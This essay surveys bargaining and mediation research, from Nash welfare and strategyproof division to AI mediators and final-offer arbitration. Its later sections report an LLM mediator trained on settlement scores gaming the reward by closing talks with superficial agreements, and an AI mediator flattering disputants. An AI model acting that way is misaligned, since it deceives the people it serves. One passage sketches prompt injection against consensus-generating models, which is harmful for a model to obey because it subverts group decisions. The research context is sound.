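Some aggregators divide resources, such as computing time shared by a company's teams. A popular approach is to maximise Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities, which extends the Nash solution to a group. Network engineers have long used it to share bandwidth, according to *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2012).

*Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026) extends the earlier limit on lying under this rule to voters who divide a budget among projects. A voter who lies can at most double their utility, even if each extra dollar for a project is worth less to them than the last. When everyone acts strategically, the group can also lose. *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (2016) studies a version in which people spend budgets in an artificial market, and finds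 that Nash welfare can fall by a factor of about 1.45 in equilibrium.

A designer can further reduce the gain from lying, but only by giving up some Nash welfare. Bei and colleagues show that if a rule limits a liar's utility to r times what they would get by being honest, where r is between 1 and 2, it can't guarantee a large group much more than r/2 of the maximum Nash welfare. A rule that lets people gain at most 20 per cent by lying can guarantee at most about 60 per cent of the maximum, and a fully strategyproof rule about half.

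Cole and colleagues found a way to remove the incentive to lie altogether, which they call the partial-allocation mechanism. It first finds the division that maximises Nash welfare. It then gives each person only a fraction of their share and discards the rest. For two people, Ana's fraction is

(Ben's utility in this division) / (Ben's utility if Ana were absent).

In a larger group, the products of the other people's utilities replace Ben's utility. The more someone's presence lowers the others' utilities, the more that person loses.

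In the earlier fruit example, Ana values the apples at 60 points and the pears at 40, and Ben values them the other way round. The Nash solution gives Ana the apples and Ben the pears, so each gets 60 points. Without Ana, Ben would get both crates, worth 100 points to him, so her fraction is 60/100. She gets 60 per cent of the apples, worth 36 points to her, and Ben likewise gets 60 per cent of the pears, worth 36 points to him.

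Ana no longer gains from her earlier lie, reporting 41 for the apples and 59 for the pears. Her share before the reduction is again worth 66 points, but Ben's falls to 51, so she keeps only 51 per cent of hers. That leaves her with about 34 points, instead of the 36 she gets by being honest. In general, her final payoff is her true utility times Ben's reported utility, divided by 100, and she can't affect the 100. The program maximises the product of the reported utilities, so if she is honest, it also maximises her payoff.

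To keep people honest, the mechanism discards 40 per cent of the fruit in this example. Both people would be better off if they each got half of each crate, worth 50 points, without reporting anything. The mechanism is more useful in larger groups with varied tastes. If ten people each want a different item, nobody's presence reduces what the others can have, so everyone gets exactly what they want, whereas an even split would give each person only a tenth of it. But if all ten want the same item, the mechanism discards 61 per cent of it, and an even split is clearly better.

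Cole and colleagues prove that their first mechanism always gives each person at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of their utility under the Nash solution, and that no strategyproof rule can guarantee everyone more than half. They also offer a second mechanism for cases where many people compete for each item. Suppose everyone has one unit of artificial money, and let p be the price at which an item's supply equals demand. The mechanism divides each item's p by p rounded up to a whole number, and guarantees everyone the lowest of these fractions of their Nash utility. A price of 9.5 gives 95 per cent, and a price of 1.1 gives 55 per cent. They had in mind sales like the Czechoslovak privatisation of the early 1990s, in which most eligible citizens used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms.

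The aggregator must discard what it withholds, because if Ana expects to get some of the leftover fruit later, lying may once again benefit her. A computer cluster can leave machines idle for an hour, but two people looking at a pile of apples and pears may well ignore the aggregator and share them.

### Asking only for directions

Many lies about preferences exaggerate how strongly someone feels, and an aggregator could avoid them by not asking about strength. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag et al., 2025) studies a mediator who knows only which direction each person would like to move from any proposal. Directions may also be easier to report, since most people can say that they would like the radio a little quieter but not how many units of utility that is worth.

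Gupta and colleagues prove that no algorithm with only this information can find the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in every problem. Suppose Ana wants the office radio at volume 0 and Ben wants it at 100. For each of them, failing to agree would be as bad as getting the other's ideal volume. Ben's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from his ideal. The table shows how the solutions depend on Ana's dissatisfaction.

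| Ana's dissatisfaction grows with | Nash solution | Kalai-Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|
| The distance itself | 42 | 38 |
| The square of the distance | 50 | 50 |
| The fourth power of the distance | 60 | 62 |

In every row, Ana wants to turn the radio down and Ben wants to turn it up at any volume between 0 and 100. A mediator who knows only these directions can't tell the three cases apart and has to give them all the same answer. The table also shows why Ana might lie to a program that asks for utilities. If the middle row is the truth, she gains 8 or 12 points of volume by claiming that even a little noise bothers her a lot.

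Gupta and colleagues add up the directions in which people want to move, weighting each person's pull by the distance to their ideal point. Without the weights, Ana's pull down and Ben's pull up would cancel out everywhere, and the volume would stay wherever it started. With them, at a volume of 80, Ana pulls down with a weight of 80 and Ben pulls up with a weight of 20, so the mediator lowers the volume until the pulls balance at 50. They call the result the direction-based bargaining solution, or DiBS. The mediator can find both the directions and the ideal points by repeatedly asking people which of two proposals they prefer.

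Under some technical conditions, DiBS reaches an efficient agreement, and stretching anyone's utility scale never changes that agreement. In one simulation, ten agents chose positions on a plane. Gupta and colleagues then distorted five agents' utilities without changing which outcomes those agents preferred. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions shifted in favour of those five, while the DiBS solution stayed the same.

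But DiBS doesn't stop people from lying about their ideal points, a tactic that Gupta and colleagues don't examine. On a single scale, each person's weighted pull is the gap between the current proposal and their ideal, so the pulls balance at the mean of the ideals. For the five colleagues choosing how formal their assistant should sound, DiBS gives 50. If the person who wants 70 answers every question as if they wanted 100, the result rises to 56.

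DiBS also ignores the disagreement point. This makes threats useless, but it may leave someone worse off than having no agreement. If Ana would rather work in another room than put up with a volume above 40, DiBS still proposes 50.

### The Habermas Machine

People can also state their preferences in their own words. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine uses language models to write a statement that a group with different opinions can endorse. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Each participant writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts perhaps 32 possible group statements. Another uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system then combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule based on comparing each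 pair of options. Participants criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised one.

In experiments with groups of up to five people, participants preferred statements written by the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, to those written by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The experiments don't show what happens when people write opinions to influence the outcome, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system assumes sincere input.

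The Habermas Machine uses only rankings, which offers some protection against exaggeration. An earlier version combined predicted scores, but this was changed partly because people could gain by overstating how much they like or dislike an option. With rankings, putting a statement last counts the same whether a person hates it or only mildly prefers all the others.

But people can still gain by ranking a popular rival last. Suppose five people rank three statements:

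| Person | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A, B, C |
| 3 | B, A, C |
| 4 | B, C, A |
| 5 | C, A, B |

Majorities prefer A to B and A to C, so A wins. If person 3, who likes B best, ranks A last, a majority appears to prefer C to A, while majorities still prefer A to B and B to C. The Schulze method compares the strengths of these majorities and produces a tie between A and B, so person 3's favourite now has a chance of winning.

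Other voting rules share this problem with the Schulze method, since the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that picks a single winner from three or more options. Producing a full ranking instead doesn't help much. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) shows that with five or more options and an even number of voters, no strategyproof rule both treats voters alike and respects their unanimous preferences. This result assumes that people judge a group ranking by how many pairs of options it orders the same way they do.

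At the drafting stage of the Habermas Machine, a model would predict person 3's ranking from their written opinion, rather than have them submit one. Person 3 would therefore have to write an opinion that leads the model to predict they would rank A last. A vehement opinion might do this, and it might also change which statements the system drafts. But it might backfire if the model predicts that person 3 would dislike every compromise and ranks the compromises in an order that doesn't help person 3.

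Tessler and colleagues report that the first statements gave majority and minority views roughly proportional weight, but the statements revised after critiques gave minority views more than their share. Someone in the minority might therefore gain by writing a harsher critique than they believe. This is only a guess, because the participants had no particular reason to exaggerate. People who use the system repeatedly might also learn what works, and Tessler and colleagues call for adversarial testing to find out whether they do.

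*Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (2025) and *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) examine a different kind of manipulation, in which someone plants instructions for the model, such as telling it to forget all the other opinions and support a particular policy. In the 2025 paper, additional training and layers of defence made models much more robust but gave limited protection against attacks aimed at ambiguous consensus. Such defences probably wouldn't stop exaggeration, because a strong opinion, unlike a planted instruction, is a legitimate input even if its author doesn't hold it.

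*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to the question. On its public platform, AI agents interview their users, then write opinions, propose group statements and rank those statements on the users' behalf. The Schulze method again combines the rankings. Low and colleagues worried that agents would write statements to win instead of to represent their users. They compared the platform's method with nine others in ten deliberations, using two language models as judges. The platform's method produced the most representative statements, even compared with methods that separated writing from ranking.

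This is mildly reassuring about agents that are trying to represent their users, but nobody had told these agents to exaggerate. A user could easily do so, because the platform accepts agents that people run themselves, with their own instructions, and every agent can read all the opinions before proposing a statement. A user could tell an agent to find the most popular rival and rank it last in every deliberation it joins. Person 3 would have had to work out this strategy alone, and for just one question.

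## Mediators who can propose but not impose

Ana and Ben have each demanded $75 of the $100, but each would privately settle for $50. Neither wants to say so first, because in Abreu and Gul's war of attrition, anyone who proposes a compromise reveals that they are flexible, and the other side can then hold out for its full demand. So they may both insist on $75 for weeks, even though a deal that suits both is available.

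Mediation seems to work, even though mediators can't impose terms and often know nothing that the parties don't. Fanning (2019), in *Mediation in reputational bargaining*, cites a 1991 study of custody disputes. Parents randomly assigned to mediation settled 89 per cent of their cases out of court, compared with 28 per cent in the control group.

### Asking each side in private

John Dunlop, a veteran mediator and former US secretary of labor, described a classic technique. The mediator asks Ana and Ben separately whether they would accept $50. If both say yes, the mediator brings them together and announces that they have a deal. Otherwise the mediator says nothing, and both go back to demanding $75. Saying yes seems safe for Ana, because Ben finds out only if he has said yes too.

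Fanning examined this technique in a version of Abreu and Gul's model, with its mix of flexible and obstinate people, and found that it fails. Suppose all flexible people say yes. If Ana says yes and hears nothing, she knows that Ben said no and must be obstinate, so she has no reason to wait and takes the remaining $25. A flexible Ben can foresee this. Against a flexible Ana, he gets $50 by saying yes but $75 by saying no, because she then concludes that he is obstinate. So he says no, and Ana, reasoning the same way, says no too.

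It doesn't help if flexible people say yes only some of the time. Ana then learns less from the mediator's silence, but she still learns something. If she had said no, the mediator would have stayed silent whatever Ben said, and she would have learned nothing. People who say yes therefore end up more pessimistic about the other side than people who say no, and have more reason to give way. Fanning proves that even a small difference makes the technique fail. On at least one side, everyone who said yes gives way as soon as the mediator stays silent, so the other side does better by saying no, and the outcome is the same as without a mediator.

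Dunlop's technique can work in a different kind of bargaining problem. Fanning discusses a 2003 model by Jarque and colleagues in which some people could never agree without a mediator. Suppose buyers insist on a price of $1 and sellers on $4. A buyer who would pay up to $3 and a seller who would take $2 can't agree on either price, but both would accept $2.50. These extra deals can make it worthwhile to answer the mediator honestly. In Fanning's model, any pair that includes a flexible person eventually agrees anyway, so the mediator has no extra deals to offer.

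### Why the mediator must sometimes stay silent

Fanning's remedy is for the mediator to sometimes stay silent even when both people have said yes, so Ana can't be sure what silence means.

Suppose that a quarter of people are obstinate, and that the mediator announces 79 per cent of the deals that both sides have accepted. Out of 100 people in Ben's position, 25 are obstinate and 75 say yes. If Ana says yes too, the mediator announces a deal with about 59 of those 75. That leaves 16 flexible people and 25 obstinate ones, so when Ana hears nothing, she thinks there is a 61 per cent chance that Ben is obstinate. In general, if z is the original chance that he is obstinate and b is the chance that the mediator announces an accepted deal, the chance after silence is

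z/(1 − (1 − z)b).

At 61 per cent, Ana has no reason to give way at once. She returns to the war of attrition and, if delay costs her 10 per cent a week, may hold out for up to ten weeks. This makes saying no less attractive to a flexible Ben. He can still get $75 from a flexible Ana in the end, but the wait reduces its average value to just under $50, so he does slightly better by saying yes.

The table shows how this changes with the mediator's policy, assuming that a quarter of people are obstinate and that all other flexible people say yes.

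| Accepted deals the mediator announces | Chance that Ben is obstinate, after silence | Value to a flexible Ben of saying no to a flexible Ana | Should he say yes to $50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | $39 | Yes |
| 79% | 61% | just under $50 | Yes, barely |
| 95% | 87% | $66 | No |
| 100% | 100% | $75 | No |

Without a mediator, a flexible person expects $25. They expect about $34 if a mediator announces half of the accepted deals, and about $40 if the mediator announces 79 per cent of them. The mediator does best by announcing as many accepted deals as possible without making it profitable to say no.

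The mediator has to withhold more deals when more people are obstinate. If obstinate people are very rare, the mediator can announce nearly every accepted deal. If half of all people are obstinate, the mediator can announce only 38 per cent of accepted deals, and a flexible person expects about $30. Once more than about 62 per cent are obstinate, the method stops working.

The silence can be accidental. If each side's yes has an 11 per cent chance of being lost or misunderstood, a mediator who announces every deal they know about will announce about 79 per cent of the deals both sides accepted.

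### When to propose a deal

In *Optimal Dynamic Mediation*, Fanning (2023) works out the best timing for a mediator's proposals. The mediator starts by asking both people whether they are flexible. If both are, the mediator proposes a deal early, often at once. If only one is, the mediator waits before suggesting that this person accept the other's demand.

The wait discourages people from pretending to be obstinate. Suppose half of all people are obstinate and demand $75. An honest flexible person meets an obstinate opponent half the time and gets $25, which adds $12.50 to their average payoff. A flexible person who pretends to be obstinate meets an honest flexible one half the time and gets $75, which adds $37.50. If a delay reduces the value of these deals by 10 per cent, the honest person loses $1.25 and the pretender loses $3.75. Because pretending now pays less, the mediator can bring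 forward more of the deals between flexible people.

In this example, the mediator can propose an immediate deal to about 55 per cent of flexible pairs, up from 38 per cent under the simpler method. A flexible person expects about $32. If Ana hears nothing at first, the chance that Ben is obstinate rises from 50 to 69 per cent, and then gradually to 91 per cent. At that point the mediator starts advising flexible people to give way to obstinate opponents. If Ana doesn't get this advice, the chance that Ben is obstinate falls to 75 per cent, because he may be a flexible person whose deal is still to come.

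When obstinate people are common enough, the argument for waiting reverses, because delay hurts an honest flexible person more than a pretender. If 80 per cent of people are obstinate, the delayed deals are worth 0.8 × $25 = $20 to the honest person and 0.2 × $75 = $15 to the pretender. Fanning shows that no mediator can then improve on direct bargaining. For risk-neutral people dividing a sum of money, mediation helps only if the chance that someone is obstinate is lower than the share they demand. With 80 per cent of people obstinate, a mediator could therefore help if the demands were $90 each, but not if they were $75.

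A mediator can do more when people dislike risk or have several things to divide. Suppose Ana and Ben each demand all the apples and pears in the earlier fruit example, and each has an even chance of winning. Each gets 50 points on average, minus what they lose from the delay. A mediator can propose that Ana take the apples and Ben the pears, which gives each 60 points. In such cases, mediation can help no matter how common obstinate people are.

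Good mediation can also backfire. In an extension of his 2019 model, Fanning lets people choose among several demands. Better help for people who make large demands can encourage more people to make them, and can leave flexible people worse off than without a mediator. A service that helps only when the two sides' demands are far apart may have this effect.

### What the power to impose adds

An arbitrator can do better. Suppose again that half of all people are obstinate and demand $75. The arbitrator asks each person which type they are and rules immediately. Two flexible people get $50 each, a flexible person facing an obstinate one gets $25, and two people who say they are obstinate never get anything. An honest flexible person expects 0.5 × $50 + 0.5 × $25 = $37.50. One who pretends to be obstinate expects 0.5 × $75 + 0.5 × $0, which is also $37.50, so nobody gains by pretending and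 there is no delay.

A mediator can't copy this, because a pretender who meets an obstinate opponent can give way later and take the $25. The table shows a flexible person's expected payoff when obstinate people demand $75.

| Help available | Half of people obstinate | 80 per cent obstinate |
|---|---|---|
| None | $25 | $25 |
| Private acceptance with some silence | about $30 | $25 |
| Best possible mediation | about $32 | $25 |
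| Power to impose | $37.50 | $30 |

In the right-hand column, mediation achieves nothing, while the arbitrator gets every flexible person a deal without delay. But the arbitrator's method depends on forbidding a deal between two people who both claim to be obstinate. Fanning doubts this is practical, because if the two later want to settle, neither has a reason to ask a court to stop them.

### A mediator in the laboratory

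The economist Roger Myerson showed that a mediator with no power and no information of their own can still make peace more likely by concealing some of what each side confides. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2011) later built a model on this idea, and *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested it.

In the model, Ana and Ben each know privately whether they are strong or weak. If they fight over the $100, it shrinks to, say, $70. A strong person gets all $70 against a weak one, while two equally matched people get $35 each. Ana and Ben can exchange messages directly, or each can privately tell a mediator whether they are strong or weak. The mediator then recommends a split or walks out, which leads to a fight.

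The best mediator sometimes walks out when somebody claims to be strong, since otherwise every weak person would claim it too. The mediator also conceals who is weak. Suppose Ana is strong and the mediator recommends $50 each. She would get $70 by fighting a weak Ben and $35 by fighting a strong one, so she should accept only if the chance that he is strong is at least 57 per cent. The mediator therefore chooses which pairs get this recommendation so that the chance is just high enough for her to accept. In this model, unlike Fanning's, a mediator can prevent as many fights as an arbitrator whose rulings bind everyone who agrees to take part.

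In the main experiment, a computer played the mediator and followed the best rule, which the experimenters announced to everyone. People were more honest with the computer than with each other, and in particular more willing to admit they were weak. But they fought just as often as people who exchanged messages directly.

One reason is that the method leaves no room for error. If even a few weak people claim to be strong, the chance that Ben is strong falls below 57 per cent, and every strong Ana should then reject the even split. Not all participants did so, but enough did to cancel the benefit of mediation. Casella and colleagues also point out that the same rule has several equilibria, some much less peaceful than others, and that many mistakes did little harm to the participants who made them but caused a lot of conflict.

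Fanning's method could have a similar weakness. When the mediator announces 79 per cent of accepted deals, a flexible Ben gains only about 25 cents by saying yes to a flexible Ana, so a small misjudgement could lead him to say no. If the mediator announces only half, Ben gains $11. A cautious designer might prefer to announce only half, even though this reduces a flexible person's expected payoff from about $40 to $34.

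### What good mediators do

Larsen, Lu and Zhang (2021), in *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, studied 78,950 negotiations over used cars at six auction houses. When the highest bid was below the seller's secret minimum, an employee mediated by phone, relaying offers between the seller and the buyer. About 59 per cent of these talks ended in a sale. A mediator at the 75th percentile was 22 per cent more likely to close a deal than one at the 25th.

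The better mediators made agreement more likely in each round rather than keeping people talking for longer. When the two sides disagreed, the talks were if anything slightly less likely to continue. Larsen and colleagues explain this with a result from the theory of trade. To get honest answers about what a car is worth to each side, a mediator has to let some deals fail, even when the buyer values the car more than the seller does. If buyers and sellers know that the mediator will always try again, they have good reason to misstate their limits and wait.

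The records don't show what the mediators had committed themselves to, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The auction houses also didn't assign mediators at random, though the differences persisted after the researchers accounted for the car, the buyer and the seller.

Mediators had little effect on prices. This suggests that the better ones didn't systematically favour buyers or sellers, but it doesn't rule out pressure on whichever side was more flexible. If the more flexible side was sometimes the buyer and sometimes the seller, the effects on the average price would cancel out.

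*Mediation in Bargaining* (Larsen, Lu and Zhang, 2020), an earlier version of the study, describes how one mediator closed a sale. The seller was willing to take $3,200, but the mediator told the buyer that the seller wanted $3,600. The buyer refused and offered $3,200. The mediator then told each side that the other had accepted their offer. Like Dunlop's technique, this concealed each side's flexibility until they had agreed, and it also let both feel they had set the price. But it relied on a lie, and a buyer who knew about the trick would stop believing the prices the mediator quoted. An AI system that used it in thousands of sales would probably be easy to catch.

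The same version found that negotiations with better mediators included fewer offers to split the difference. Better mediators had their greatest advantage with sellers who brought many cars to the auction house, not on the sales that earned the house the highest fees.

### Language models as mediators

Most of the recent experiments with AI mediators have tested whether they can calm people and get them to agree. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, and OpenAI's GPT-4o played the angry buyer. Some disputes had an AI mediator based on GPT-5, some had a human novice hired online, and some had no mediator. The talks failed in 47 per cent of cases with the AI mediator, 58 per cent with the human and 54 per cent with no mediator, differences that could easily be due to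 chance.

The AI did reduce the sellers' negative emotions, while the human mediators had no clear effect on them. It also suggested a trade-off at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the humans. There was some evidence that it helped the two sides gain more in total when they cared about different issues, the situation in which mediators have the largest role in Fanning's theory.

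However, these mediators made their suggestions in a chat that both sides could read. In one dispute, a human mediator asked the seller to consider a refund if the buyer returned the jersey. The seller agreed. The buyer accepted the offer but refused to apologise and still insisted that the seller remove a bad review. The seller lost patience and the talks collapsed. Had the mediator asked each side privately, the seller could have agreed to the refund without giving the buyer a concession from which to demand more.

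In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) tested private conversations that prepared students for a dispute between housemates. An AI mediator spoke to 20 students and professional mediators spoke to 18. The AI was better at working out what the students wanted, but 36.6 per cent of its messages affirmed what they had said, compared with 18.9 per cent for the professionals. Afterwards, the AI's students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while the professionals' students rated them as less important. So a private conversation with a flattering AI may make people more stubborn. New instructions reduced the AI's affirming messages to 16.8 per cent. The students never went on to negotiate, so the effect of these conversations on settlements is unknown.

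*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used language models to play everyone involved in more than 14,000 mediations, based on 330 real disputes from China. The success rate was 82 per cent when the parties had no special instructions. It fell to 29 per cent when the researchers told one party to compete, and to 11 per cent when they told all of them to. When they told all the parties to accommodate each other, 97 per cent of the talks succeeded, but the parties were slightly less satisfied than with no special instructions, so a higher success rate doesn't always mean more satisfied parties.

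*ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence on what happens when developers reward settlement. The researchers trained a mediator in simulated disputes, using another language model to score how fully it had resolved each one. This raised the success rate from 77 to 91 per cent and shortened talks from an average of 11.6 turns to 10.3. But a measure of how far the parties' attitudes had improved rose by only about 2 per cent. Mediators also sometimes exploited the scoring by ending talks with a superficial agreement before dealing with everyone's claims.

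*From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) scores the quality of messages that language models write to calm arguments on Reddit. *ProMediate* (2025) tests how much a mediator increases consensus in a group and how quickly it intervenes.

None of the four experiments on disputes measured whether the mediator pressed the more flexible side for concessions, but there is good reason to expect it. Suppose Ana tells the mediator that she could live with $35, and Ben says he will never take less than $65. The easiest way to get a deal is to propose $35 for Ana and $65 for Ben, which gives Ana the smaller share because she was open. Hale and Gratch's mediators had the information they needed to do something similar, because they could see how much each side cared about each issue. The human mediators also had a motive, since they earned a bonus only if the two sides agreed.

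A direct test would run the same dispute twice, swap which side refuses to concede, and compare the terms and the number of concessions the mediator asks of each side. Chen and colleagues came close to this in simulations where they made one randomly chosen party more competitive or more accommodating. They reported how often the talks succeeded and how satisfied the parties were, but not what each side conceded.

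### Designing an AI mediator

An AI mediator that asks for private acceptances must also avoid revealing the answers through its behavior. If it replies more slowly or more warmly when both sides have said yes, Ana can guess what its silence means. It could avoid this by sending the same message at a fixed time after every failure. It would also be safer to have a simple program handle the answers and use the language model only for conversation, since some of the delegates Liu tested revealed their owner's limit in most negotiations. The operator must also keep the answers from anyone who might later arbitrate the dispute, because otherwise saying yes to the mediator is as risky as conceding in public.

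Sticking to the rule may be harder than keeping the secret. The mediator must sometimes withhold a deal after Ana and Ben have both told it they accept $50, even though announcing the deal would then make both better off. But if they expect it to relent, the process becomes Dunlop's original technique again and they have no reason to say yes. Asking again has much the same effect. If a quarter of people are obstinate and the mediator has a 79 per cent chance of announcing a deal each time both sides accept, one silence raises the chance that Ben is obstinate to 61 per cent, two raise it to 88 per cent and three to 97 per cent.

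A program can follow such a rule more reliably than a person, and its operator can publish the code. But the operator mustn't publish the random draw after each failure, because Ana could then see whether chance or Ben caused the silence. An independent auditor could check the draws across thousands of cases without revealing any single one. Even a rule that everyone trusts may not be enough, as Casella and colleagues found with their computer mediator.

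The mediator's incentives also have to fit the rule. Fanning argues that nobody should reward mediators for early agreements, and notes that professional mediators usually charge by the hour. A company that charged for each settlement, or trained its model to maximise the share of talks that end in a deal, would reward the model for breaking its silence and for asking more of whoever gives way most easily. The company could instead charge the same fee whether or not the talks succeed, and train the model on disputes in which ending without a deal sometimes counts as correct.

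## Arbitration and procedures that make extreme claims costly

If Ana and Ben can't agree even with a mediator's help, they can ask an arbitrator to divide the $100. Neither can then win by outlasting the other, but their demands may still affect the award. Suppose the arbitrator splits the difference, giving Ana the average of what she demands and what Ben offers her. If she demands $60 and he offers $40, she gets $50. If she demands $100 instead, she gets $70. Ben's best response is to offer nothing, which brings the award back to $50. (A median resists this kind of exaggeration in a larger group, but the median of two figures is just their average.)

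Splitting the difference also discourages settlement. Suppose both start from these extremes, and Ana then lowers her demand to $60 to advance the talks. If Ben concedes nothing in return and the arbitrator learns of her concession, her award falls from $50 to $30. Each dollar she concedes costs her 50 cents, so both have a reason to concede nothing before the hearing. Economists call this the chilling effect. It is weaker but still present if the arbitrator gives equal weight to the midpoint and the facts of the case. Each extra dollar Ana demands then raises her award by 25 cents.

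In *Empirical Models of Arbitrator Behavior Under Conventional Arbitration*, Bloom analysed the decisions of arbitrators who were free to impose any award. They tended to split the difference between the final offers, and Bloom found almost no evidence that they systematically took the facts into account. Much of the variation in their awards remained unexplained. This doesn't prove that the offers caused the awards. If both sides expect the arbitrator to favour about $50 and place their offers equally far above and below it, a $50 award will fall halfway between the offers even if the arbitrator ignores them.

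### Final-offer arbitration

Under final-offer arbitration, each side submits one figure, and the arbitrator must choose whichever is closer to the award they consider fair. An extreme demand is risky because it makes the other side's figure more likely to win. Major League Baseball has settled salary disputes this way since the 1970s, and the United States has used the method for some medical billing disputes since 2022.

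The economist Henry Farber worked out in 1980 what the two sides should propose. Suppose Ana proposes that she should get y₁, and Ben proposes that she should get a smaller amount, y₂. They don't know which award the arbitrator prefers, but they share a belief about it, with density f. Let F(t) be the chance that the preferred award is below t. Ben's proposal wins if the preferred award is below the midpoint, M = (y₁ + y₂)/2, so Ana's average award is

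y₁ − (y₁ − y₂)F(M).

Ana chooses y₁ to make this as large as possible, and Ben chooses y₂ to make it as small as possible. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

1 − F(M) = (y₁ − y₂)f(M)/2 for Ana, and

F(M) = (y₁ − y₂)f(M)/2 for Ben.

The right-hand sides are the same, so F(M) must be 1/2. The midpoint is therefore the median of their belief, m, each side wins half the time, and the gap between the proposals is

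y₁ − y₂ = 1/f(m).

If the belief is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $10, the gap is 10 × √(2π), or about $25. With a median of $50, Ana proposes about $62.50 for herself and Ben proposes about $37.50 for her. The table shows what happens if Ben proposes $37.50 and Ana proposes other amounts.

| Ana's proposal | Her chance of winning | Her average award | Her award if the arbitrator splits the difference |
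|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 73% | $46.70 | $43.75 |
| $62.50 | 50% | $50 | $50 |
| $75 | 27% | $47.50 | $56.25 |
| $100 | 3% | $39.40 | $68.75 |

Final-offer arbitration therefore penalizes extreme demands but doesn't make the two sides' proposals converge. If both proposed $50, Ana could raise her figure to $51 at no risk, because she would still get $50 if she lost. The gap between the proposals can even span the full range of awards the parties think possible. If they believe that every award from $40 to $60 is equally likely, the formula gives a gap of $20, so Ana proposes $60 and Ben $40.

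### Do people settle more often?

Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1990) tested these methods in the laboratory in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, later published in *Econometrica* (1992). They used the same distribution of "fair" awards for each method, so that the arbitrator was equally unpredictable. Disputes were much rarer when there was no arbitrator and people who failed to agree got nothing. Final-offer arbitration led to at least as many disputes as conventional arbitration, in which the arbitrator can impose any award. Under conventional arbitration, people settled more often when the awards varied more, which suggests that they disliked the risk.

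But the experiment did not test the main argument for final offers. The conventional awards came from a fixed distribution, so nobody could get a larger award by demanding more. Final-offer arbitration did no better than conventional arbitration that ignores the parties' demands, but it might still do better than conventional arbitration that splits the difference.

The timing of the proposals also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024), 204 students took part in 1,530 negotiations. One person in each pair had a claim against the other and knew whether it was strong (worth $3.75 on average) or weak (worth $1.75). The other person knew only that a third of claims were strong, and made a single settlement offer. Arbitration cost each of them 75 cents.

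Under conventional arbitration, 41 per cent of the pairs failed to settle. Under final-offer arbitration, 56 per cent failed to settle when they negotiated before submitting their proposals, and 37 per cent when they negotiated afterwards. The difference between 41 and 37 per cent could easily be due to chance. Most earlier experiments, including the one by Ashenfelter and colleagues, had tested only negotiation before submission. The default rules of the American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit arbitration provider, are closer to negotiation after submission, because the parties exchange proposals two weeks before the hearing and can still settle.

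Negotiating before submitting proposals works badly because refusing an offer makes a weak claim look strong, so the other side then submits a generous proposal to the arbitrator. Someone with a weak claim can expect $1.80 after costs by refusing to settle, compared with $1 under conventional arbitration. Many people didn't realise they had to offer that much to settle. About 27 per cent of offers were between $1 and $1.79, and people with weak claims rejected 68 per cent of those they received. If the proposals come first, they give some information about the claim before anyone makes a settlement offer, although people with weak claims sometimes bluff.

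In a companion experiment, the claimant made the settlement demand instead. Final-offer arbitration then led to more disputes than conventional arbitration, by 10 percentage points when talks came before proposals and 6 when proposals came first, though the evidence for the smaller difference was weak. So a designer who chooses final-offer arbitration should probably have the parties submit proposals before talks, but shouldn't expect more settlements than under a conventional arbitrator who ignores demands.

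### Excessive claims that backfire

Final-offer arbitration requires an arbitrator with some idea of a fair award, but the procedure that Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn analyse needs no such arbitrator. Both people state a claim, and then each names a risk of collapse. Whoever names the lower risk proposes a compromise, and the other either accepts it or runs that risk to pursue their own claim.

Suppose again that Ana is risk neutral and Ben's utility is the square root of his money, so that the Nash solution gives Ana $67 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives her $62. If the rules forbid revising claims, Ana and Ben can compromise only by settling on one of the two claims. Suppose Ana claims $90 and Ben claims $50. Ben would accept up to a 55 per cent risk of collapse to pursue his $50, because Ana's claim leaves him only $10. Ana would accept a risk of only up to 44 per cent to pursue her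 $90, because Ben's claim leaves her $50.

Ben can therefore secure an even split by naming 50 per cent. If Ana names a higher figure, he proposes $50 each, and she accepts because a 50 per cent risk is too much for her. If she names a lower figure, she makes the proposal, but the risk is too small to make him accept $10, so she does best to propose $50 each.

If Ana had claimed $67, she would have got it. She would have been willing to run a risk of up to 25 per cent to pursue her claim, and Ben only 18 per cent, because her smaller claim leaves him with more to lose. In general, the person whose proposed split gives the larger product of the two people's utilities is in the stronger position. The Nash solution gives the largest possible product, so both people claim what they would receive under it.

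If the rules allow unlimited revision, the proposer can suggest any division. Large claims no longer weaken the claimant, so both people claim the full $100 and compete over the probabilities they name. If Ana names 50 per cent, Ben can name 49 per cent and offer her $51, which is all she could expect from insisting on $100. If she names 20 per cent, she becomes the proposer but must offer Ben $64 to stop him insisting on his claim. Both therefore name about 38 per cent, which leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

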